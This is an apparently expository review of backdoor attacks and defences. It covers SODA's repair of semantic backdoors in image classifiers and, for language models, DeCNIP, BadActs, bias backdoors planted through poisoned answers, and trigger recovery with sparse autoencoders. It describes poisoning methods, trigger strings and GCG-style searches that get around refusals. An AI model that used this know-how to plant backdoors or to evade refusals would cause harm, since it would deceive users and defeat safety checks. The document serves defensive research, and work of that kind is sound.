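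Changing the output weights also cannot separate two images that produce identical values in the hidden neurons, because the last layer computes the class scores from those values. This would matter if training on the mislabelled cars led the earlier layers to produce the same values for a green car as for a real frog. SODA can also change the weights leading into the responsible neurons, which might separate the two, but it leaves the rest of the network fixed, so a backdoor that begins in earlier layers might need a broader repair.

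The feasibility study provides little evidence about hybrid neurons, because it classed neurons that stood out on both trigger images and clean images as neither "guilty" nor "benign". Its percentages therefore leave out the neurons most likely to serve both purposes.

Cheng and colleagues considered advanced attacks, in which the attacker controls training and can hide a backdoor among ordinary neurons. A green-car backdoor may share neurons with normal classification even if the attacker doesn't try to hide it, because the network also uses its neurons for "green" and "wheels" to recognise ordinary frogs and cars.

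### Does the repaired network recognise green cars?

Even with an attack success rate of zero, a repaired network might classify all seven green cars in a test as trucks.

This matters most when a wrong answer is dangerous. One of SODA's traffic-sign networks classified "turn left" signs on a dark background as a 20 km/h speed limit. A repaired network that classified those signs as "turn right" would get the same perfect score as one that classified them correctly, but it could send a car the wrong way.

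Sun and colleagues don't aim to classify trigger images correctly, and seven green cars are too few to noticeably affect overall accuracy.

The repair loss trains the network to classify the reconstructed cars as cars. This gives some reason to expect that its predictions for real green cars that resemble them will also shift towards "car".

Sun and colleagues already had the trigger images, so they could easily measure the result by reporting the share that each repaired network assigns to the true class. They could report the same share for a clean network, because rare cars may be hard to recognise even without a backdoor. If the clean network recognised six of the seven green cars, a repaired network that also recognised six would have recovered normal performance.

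### Can the backdoor return?

A repair may delete what a network learned from the poisoned images, or it may only suppress the resulting behaviour. The attack success rate can be zero in either case.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested for this difference. (A different Min led the work on unlearning and relearning.) They briefly retrained repaired networks on a small dataset that included a few trigger images with the attacker's label. The attack success rate rose by about 82 percentage points on average in networks repaired with ANP, and by about 85 points in those repaired with feature shift tuning. Clean networks retrained the same way did not acquire the backdoor, which suggests that the repaired networks had kept part of it.

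One repair that Min and colleagues tested, which used the real trigger images with correct labels, held up well under the brief retraining. In a CIFAR-10 ResNet18, the average attack success rate was 1.3 per cent after the repair and 2.2 per cent after the retraining. A repair based on reconstructed triggers was less durable. They conclude that current reconstruction methods do not recover all the features that a backdoor uses.

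To see how close each repaired network was to its backdoored original, they mixed the two sets of weights:

(1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

Here W₀ denotes the backdoored network's weights, W₁ the repaired network's weights, and t the repaired network's share of the mixture. With most repairs, the attack success rate rose above 20 per cent once the backdoored network's share exceeded half. With the repair based on real trigger images, the rate stayed low until that share exceeded 80 per cent.

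Their own repair, Path-Aware Minimization, uses reconstructed trigger images but calculates each training step at a point between the current weights and the backdoored ones. This moves the repaired network further from the backdoored one. After the brief retraining, the average attack success rate was 4.6 per cent for the ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and 7.5 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The repair lowered accuracy by about two points on CIFAR-10 and five on Tiny ImageNet.

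SODA's repairs could be fragile because it trains on reconstructed images and leaves most of the backdoored network's weights unchanged. But Min and colleagues did not test SODA, and all their triggers were patterns added to images.

A test with green cars would need a clean network as a control. Any CIFAR-10 classifier probably already has neurons for green and for wheels, so even a clean network might quickly learn to classify green cars as frogs. If it did, the backdoor's quick return in a repaired network would reveal little about what the repair left behind. A quick return would still matter to a buyer who updates the network with more data from the same supplier.

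Other inputs may also activate a backdoor after a repair has blocked the original trigger. Abad and colleagues applied NAD, one of the repairs in SODA's comparison, to CIFAR-10 networks. The original trigger then succeeded only 7 to 10 per cent of the time, but substitute triggers succeeded 63 to 85 per cent of the time. After BAN, a repair that retrains a network while disturbing its neurons, the original triggers succeeded 8 to 21 per cent of the time and the substitutes 74 to 87 per cent. Substitutes often worked even after retraining on the real trigger with correct labels, the kind of repair that held up in Min and colleagues' tests.

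These success rates probably overstate how much of the backdoor remained. The substitutes could change each colour value by up to 32 of its 255 levels, and changes that large can fool many networks that never had a backdoor. Abad and colleagues designed their search to follow the direction in which the original trigger moves the hidden neurons' values, which makes it more likely to use the backdoor. Running an equally strong search on clean networks would show how much of the effect is ordinary vulnerability.

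The substitutes also require someone to edit the image, which removes the main advantage of a semantic backdoor. A more relevant test for SODA would use unedited photographs that resemble the trigger, such as turquoise cars or green vans. The original backdoor might affect some of these, and a repair that works on seven green cars might not work on them.

### Does locating a behaviour show where to edit it?

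SODA uses causal attribution both to detect the backdoor and to choose which weights to change. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested a similar assumption, that the best place to change a fact in a language model is where the model stores it.

They studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, could complete correctly, such as which country Paris is in. To locate a fact, they used Causal Tracing, which adds noise to the model's representation of "Paris" so that the probability of "France" falls. It then restores the original values in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns. A large recovery suggests that those layers carry the information.

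They then edited the weights in different layers to make the model give a false answer. Tracing the fact to a layer did little to predict whether editing that layer would work. At layer 6, the usual choice for this editing method, the correlation between tracing and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent.

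Part of the reason is that the edits achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible improvement in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other editing methods and for tasks such as erasing a fact, which is closer to what SODA does. Across those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

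Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that an edit to one layer can override information from another. They see finding where a network carries information and finding the best place to change its answer as different problems, and they do not conclude that tracing is wrong.

This result doesn't apply directly to SODA. Hase and colleagues compared layers in language models, whereas SODA chooses neurons within a layer of an image classifier. Location and editing are also more closely linked in the last layer, where changing a neuron's weight to "frog" always changes the frog score of images that activate that neuron. But the study does show why SODA's successful repair doesn't prove that causal attribution found the neurons where the backdoor resides, since edits elsewhere might have worked too.

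Sun and colleagues tested detection at four depths but do not report repairs at those depths. Adding such repairs to the control experiment would show whether the best layer for detecting a backdoor is also the best one to edit.

### Two classes without a trigger

When SODA succeeds, it detects that the network misclassifies some cars as frogs, but not that those cars are green. Without that information, the defender can't collect trigger images to test the repair or warn users about the inputs that cause the fault.

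*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, by Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), shows how hard it can be to identify a trigger even when the target class is known. They planted 12 backdoors in an ImageNet classifier, four triggered by small patches, four by changes in visual style, and four by natural features. The natural features were a fork, which made the network output "cicada", an apple ("bucket"), a sandwich ("cellphone") and a donut ("spoonbill").

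Relabelling about one in every 1,500 training images, without altering the pictures, planted the natural-feature backdoors. These fit SODA's definition of a semantic backdoor, except that they affected images of any class rather than a single victim class. They were also weaker than SODA's backdoors. Three of the four worked on at least 40 per cent of the images, whereas the patch and style backdoors all worked on at least 80 per cent.

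Casper and colleagues then used nine methods to generate pictures that might reveal each trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at ten pictures per backdoor and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would have been right 12.5 per cent of the time. People chose correctly no more than half the time overall with any single method. They did best when they saw pictures from all nine methods together, because different methods succeeded on different triggers.

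Casper and colleagues tried an approach that closely resembles SODA's search for responsible neurons. They doubled the value of each neuron in the last hidden layer, selected the ten that most increased the target score, and generated pictures that strongly activated them. These pictures were less helpful than pictures generated directly for the target class. SODA might choose more useful neurons, because doubling has no effect on a neuron whose value is 0, but this would need its own test.

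A real defender's task would be harder in one respect, because they would not have a list of eight possible triggers. Casper and colleagues also warn that planted backdoors create unusually strong associations, so faults that arise by accident may be harder to find.

Later work gives some grounds for optimism. Berta and colleagues generated images from a model trained to classify fruit as "horse", and the images looked like fruit, although the method needed reference models. According to Abad and colleagues, a defender can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger if some other input activates it.

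The class pair that SODA identifies also makes a simple search practical. Of the 5,000 training photographs of cars in CIFAR-10, 30 (0.6 per cent) show green cars. If the defender's 2,500 clean images are a random sample, about 250 of them show cars, and the chance that at least one is green is 78 per cent. With 500 new photographs of cars, the chance rises to 95 per cent.

The defender could run these photographs through the unrepaired network and inspect every car it classifies as a frog. Some would be ordinary mistakes, but several green cars among them would reveal the trigger. The defender could then collect more green cars, keep some for testing, and retrain the network on the rest with correct labels. In experiments by Min and colleagues, this kind of repair best resisted further retraining.

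## Can the approach carry over to language models?

Sun and colleagues expect SODA to extend to text and audio, but they tested it only on image classifiers, and nobody appears to have run it on a language model. Two of its tools, changing a neuron's value and editing selected weights, also work in language models. Its search for a backdoor doesn't carry over, because it compares a short list of classes, which a language model doesn't have. In the closest experiments, researchers either edited neurons but used fixed phrases as triggers, or recovered topic triggers from a model's internals but did not try to remove them.

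### What replaces the classes?

A language model continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

If a defender treated every token as a class and ran SODA's search unchanged, a threshold of 2 would flag about 2,900 tokens in a clean model, under the idealised assumptions used earlier for image classifiers. A backdoored model might also have no abnormal token to find. For example, a backdoor that makes the model write hostile answers about one politician would produce ordinary words such as "failed" and "dishonest", which the model uses in many other contexts.

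Language models also have no victim class, because a question about a politician has many good answers, whereas a photograph of a car has one correct label. The trigger may also be spread over a text. For example, a heading, a news item or a copyright notice could trigger a backdoor that activates when the text implies the year is 2028.

Instead of a class score, a defender can measure a neuron's effect on a whole response. For a prompt x and a suspected response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the log-probability is

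S = ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

The attribution is then the average change in S when the program adds 1 to the neuron. This keeps SODA's intervention, but the defender has to know the response in advance. If the bad behaviour is a hostile tone, no single response represents it, so someone has to grade the model's answers before and after each intervention.

Language models also require more computation. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, about 459,000 in total. Testing each neuron separately on 100 prompts takes 46 million runs, or nearly 11 days at 50 runs per second. Computing the slope of S with respect to all the neurons at once takes far less computation, but a slope describes only small changes and may miss a neuron that matters only when it is strongly active.

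| Step in SODA | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Change a neuron and measure the effect on each class | Works if the defender knows which response or behaviour to measure |
| Find one class with an abnormal pattern | No short list of classes to compare |
| Find the victim class | Prompts have no true class |
| Alter clean inputs until they produce the target class | Possible as a search for words or internal changes that produce a known behaviour |
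| Retrain the weights of selected neurons | Works, with clean conversations in place of clean images |

### Text classifiers as a halfway case

Some language models do have a short list of classes, because their developers train them to sort texts. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, defended classifiers of this kind built on BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters. Their program uses clean texts to find a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. It makes the intervals as narrow as it can while keeping the class scores close to their original values. While the model is in use, the program replaces a neuron's value x with

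max(min(x, upper limit), lower limit)

UNIT later applied a similar idea to image classifiers, but with only an upper limit. To avoid altering clean texts, BadActs applies its limits only when an unusually large share of neurons have activations more than three standard deviations from their averages on clean data.

Yi and colleagues tested four kinds of trigger on four collections of texts. The table averages their results over the collections.

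| Trigger | Attack success rate after BadActs |
|---|---|
| Rare words such as "cf" | 10% |
| An inserted sentence about watching a 3D movie | 16% |
| Text rewritten in the style of the Bible | 36% |
| Text rewritten to follow a grammatical pattern | 35% |

The overall average was 23.9 per cent, compared with 71.2 per cent for the better of two methods that delete suspicious words. The defended models classified 93.1 per cent of clean texts correctly, about one percentage point less than unattacked models.

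The defence did worst on style and grammar, the two triggers that don't consist of fixed words, partly because rewriting a text can change its meaning. On a collection of hateful and harmless posts, even clean models misclassified 34 per cent of the posts rewritten in biblical style. With only two classes, every such error counts as a successful attack, so the 47 per cent attack success rate that remained after the defence overstates the backdoor's effect. None of the four triggers is a topic, and the attacker has to edit the text to add any of them.

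### Damping the neurons that respond to a trigger phrase

For models that write free text, the nearest counterpart to SODA's repair is DeCNIP, which Li, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. The backdoors in their study make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

DeCNIP first tries to recover a trigger. The program puts three exclamation marks in front of harmful requests and keeps swapping tokens until the model's output resembles its output for harmless requests. Most of the strings it finds are gibberish, such as "Hawth grpc!". Li and colleagues adapted this search from GCG, a method for finding strings that make ordinary models answer requests they would normally refuse, so finding such a string doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. Their tables include no clean models for comparison. The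 program accepts a string only if it works at least 90 per cent as often as the original trigger, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't check.

The program then compares each neuron's average value on harmful requests with the recovered trigger, A_trig, with its average on harmless and harmful requests without one, A_normal. It selects a neuron in either of two cases:

- Both averages are positive, A_trig − A_normal is greater than η, and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal is greater than λ.
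- The averages have opposite signs and differ by more than η.

Only the first case counts for the gate, one of the three sets of weights in each feed-forward layer. The table shows both applied to four invented neurons, using the Llama-2-7B values of η = 1 and λ = 0.25.

| A_normal | A_trig | Selected? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 3.5 | Yes, it rises by 1.5, or 75% |
| 10.0 | 12.0 | No, it rises by only 20% |
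| −0.4 | 0.9 | Yes, its sign changes and it moves by 1.3 |
| 4.0 | 1.0 | No, it falls without changing sign |

The last row shows a gap in the rule. A trigger might work by quieting neurons that lead to a refusal, and DeCNIP would overlook those neurons unless their sign changed. The rule also relies on observation rather than intervention, as does the "guilty" label in Sun and colleagues' feasibility study.

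The program multiplies the weights of the selected neurons, on average about 0.1 per cent of the total, by 0.1 rather than removing them, although the title mentions pruning. Li and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each with four backdoors. The average attack success rate fell from 65.2 to 2.9 per cent. The summary gives one model's rate as 0.01 per cent, but the more detailed results give 2.08, which would raise the average to a little over 3 per cent. On a sixth model, Llama-2-70B, the rate fell from 56.5 to 7.3 per cent. Li and colleagues report a separate average of 2.5 per cent for the original triggers, but don't make clear whether they used those triggers only to test the repair or also to choose the neurons.

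Seven other defences left average attack success rates of 23 to 52 per cent. The best of them, further training on safe answers, worked about as well as DeCNIP on three of the five models but did far more damage. Qwen2.5-7B solved 75 per cent of programming problems before any defence, under 1 per cent after the further training, and 73 per cent after DeCNIP.

Dampening neurons instead of deleting them makes a large difference. The table shows the results for one backdoored Llama-3.1-8B when Li and colleagues multiplied the weights by different numbers.

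| Multiplier | Attack success rate | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 86.5% | 48.9% |
| 0.5 | 15.3% | 48.8% |
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 47.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| 0 (deletion) | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Deleting about one neuron in a thousand almost destroyed the model's ability to program, so the selected neurons are clearly also used for ordinary tasks. This strongly supports reweighting neurons, as SODA does, rather than pruning them, though a defender would have to find the right multiplier for each model.

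The triggers were strings that the attacker adds to a request, namely "BadMagic", "Discussing OpenAI", "Current year: 2024" and "cf", so none was semantic. Although "Current year: 2024" mentions a date, the experiments don't show whether the model would react to a news report from 2024 that never used the phrase. In a preliminary test on Llama-2-7B, the fragment "2024" worked on 54 per cent of harmful requests, and the meaningless fragment "Cur" on 30 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that the exact form of a trigger matters little. The backdoor training may instead have weakened the model's refusals in general. The success rate without any trigger would help to distinguish between these explanations, but their tables do not give it.

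### Backdoors that borrow existing components

Certain trigger words make the Gaperon models, a family of English-French language models, continue an English prompt in another language. The developers planted this harmless backdoor during the original training. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads involved, the components that move information between positions in a text. They copied internal values from one run of the model into another and observed the effect.

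Lasnier and colleagues listed the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for the output language in normal use. The two lists shared three to six heads, an overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 when the number of shared heads is divided by the number of distinct heads across both lists. The researchers conclude that the backdoor takes over language components the model already has.

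*LLM Forensics* (2026), a later study of the same models, reports that switching off selected internal features suppressed the triggered change of language, and that switching on features linked to the trigger made clean prompts continue in the target language, mainly French. Interventions on a model's internals can therefore control a backdoor in generated text. But the researchers knew the trigger words and could check the output with a language detector. A defender would have neither advantage if the trigger were an unknown topic and the effect a subtle change of tone.

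### When the trigger is a topic and the harm is a tone

In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) studied triggers that are semantic in a similar sense to SODA's. In their main attack, Virtual Prompt Injection, the attacker uses one model to write hostile answers to ordinary questions about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI, then trains another, Llama-2-7B, on the unaltered questions paired with those answers. SODA's attacker similarly relabels unaltered photographs.

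An attack success rate no longer fits, because hostility is a matter of degree and no clear score marks the point at which an answer becomes a fault. Das and colleagues had a language model grade the hostility of each answer from 0 to 1. Answers on these topics scored 0.13 without a backdoor. With the attack, they averaged 0.37, or 0.48 when each training answer was a normal answer followed by a hostile one. Attempts to make the model more favourable lowered the score only to 0.11, probably because its answers were already friendly.

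They tried two defences. CROW uses only the suspect model and retrains it so that its internal values change more smoothly from layer to layer. It was fairly ineffective against the hostile backdoors, and it substantially lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. With some backdoors meant to make answers more favourable, it overcorrected and left the model more hostile than it had been before the attack.

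CleanGen compares the probability the suspicious model gives each token with the probability a second, trusted model gives it, and replaces suspicious tokens. It removed much more of the bias with little loss of general knowledge. However, the trusted model in these experiments was the original Llama-2-7B before the attack. A defender who has that clean model may need the suspicious one only for useful skills added by its later training.

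Das and colleagues go too far in using CROW to represent all defences that rely only on the suspicious model, including those that edit weights. CROW doesn't select neurons, so its poor results don't show whether editing a few well-chosen neurons would work better. The results do suggest that topic backdoors are hard to remove using only the suspicious model. One possible reason, according to Das and colleagues, is that a trigger phrase may affect a small set of weights, while a topic may involve changes throughout the model.

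### Recovering a topic from a known response

SODA identifies two classes but not the trigger. In a 2025 progress report, Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knows the bad behaviour, such as leaking data or writing insecure code, and worked on finding the circumstances that trigger it.

The researchers trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed response whenever a prompt matched a semantic trigger. They then measured how often each version gave that response on 100 prompts with the trigger and 100 without it.

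| Trigger | Response | With trigger | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Refuses because it doesn't like fruit | 91% | 1% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | Says that snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | Advises against pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

To interpret the models' internals, they used sparse autoencoders. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) gives the standard form. If r is the list of values at one point in the model, the autoencoder computes

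z = σ(W₁(r − b)) and r̂ = W₂z + b

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b is a constant list, and σ keeps most entries of z at zero. The list z is much longer than r, and training makes r̂ close to r. Each entry of z, called a feature, often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as fruit. This partly solves the problem that a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

The simplest method that Qin and colleagues tried is close to causal attribution. It takes harmless prompts without the trigger and calculates how a slight change in the internal values would affect the probability of the bad response. If g is the average slope of the loss for that response and d is the direction that a feature adds to the internal values, the feature's score is d · g. A strongly negative score means that adding a little of that concept makes the response more likely. A second method searches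 for a whole list of changes δ, known as a steering vector, that produces the response. It minimises

loss(δ) + λ · (sum of the absolute feature values in δ)

so that the result combines only a few features, which a person can then read.

Both methods recovered all three triggers. For the fruit model, the two best-scoring features were about fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer". The simpler method needed two rounds to find the double trigger. It pointed to snow when it started from unrelated prompts, and to fruit only after the researchers switched to prompts about snow. SODA relies on the same principle when it starts from photographs of cars.

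The astrology model was a blind test in which Hua built the model and Qin knew only the response. The search gave Qin a short list of features that included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also email and the word "usher". He wrote prompts that combined these ideas in different ways, ran them through the model, and worked out the trigger from the prompts that produced the response.

The methods failed in more realistic settings. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Given a warning about bananas as the known response, the methods pointed to food safety, gluten, thunderstorms and programming, but never to peanuts. The researchers also looked for the concept that leads an unmodified Llama to answer "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. The simpler method found a feature related to Mars in only one of the three layers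 they examined, and most of the other nine features listed for that layer were irrelevant. The search for steering vectors found some that made the models give the responses, but these vectors had no readable connection with peanuts or Mars.

Qin and colleagues call the successes weak evidence, because a fixed response may create an unusually simple mechanism and all three responses contain clues to their triggers. They don't know whether the failures occurred because realistic triggers are much harder to recover or because their methods were too crude. They describe the work as preliminary and have stopped pursuing it.

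They also didn't try to remove the backdoors. DeCNIP's selection rule is harder to use on a topic than on a trigger phrase such as "BadMagic", which adds only a meaningless word to a harmful request. If the recovered topic were fruit, a defender could write prompts about fruit and pass them to the rule. Because these prompts differ from others in their subject, the rule would select the neurons the model uses to process text about fruit in general, and damping them could make the model worse at answering ordinary questions about apples.

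The defender can avoid this problem if the trigger combines two topics, such as fruit and snow. They can compare prompts about fruit, prompts about snow and prompts about both, and select only neurons that react to the combination. If the trigger is a single topic, such as fruit, the defender would need another reference, such as a clean version of the same model, to tell which reactions to fruit are normal.
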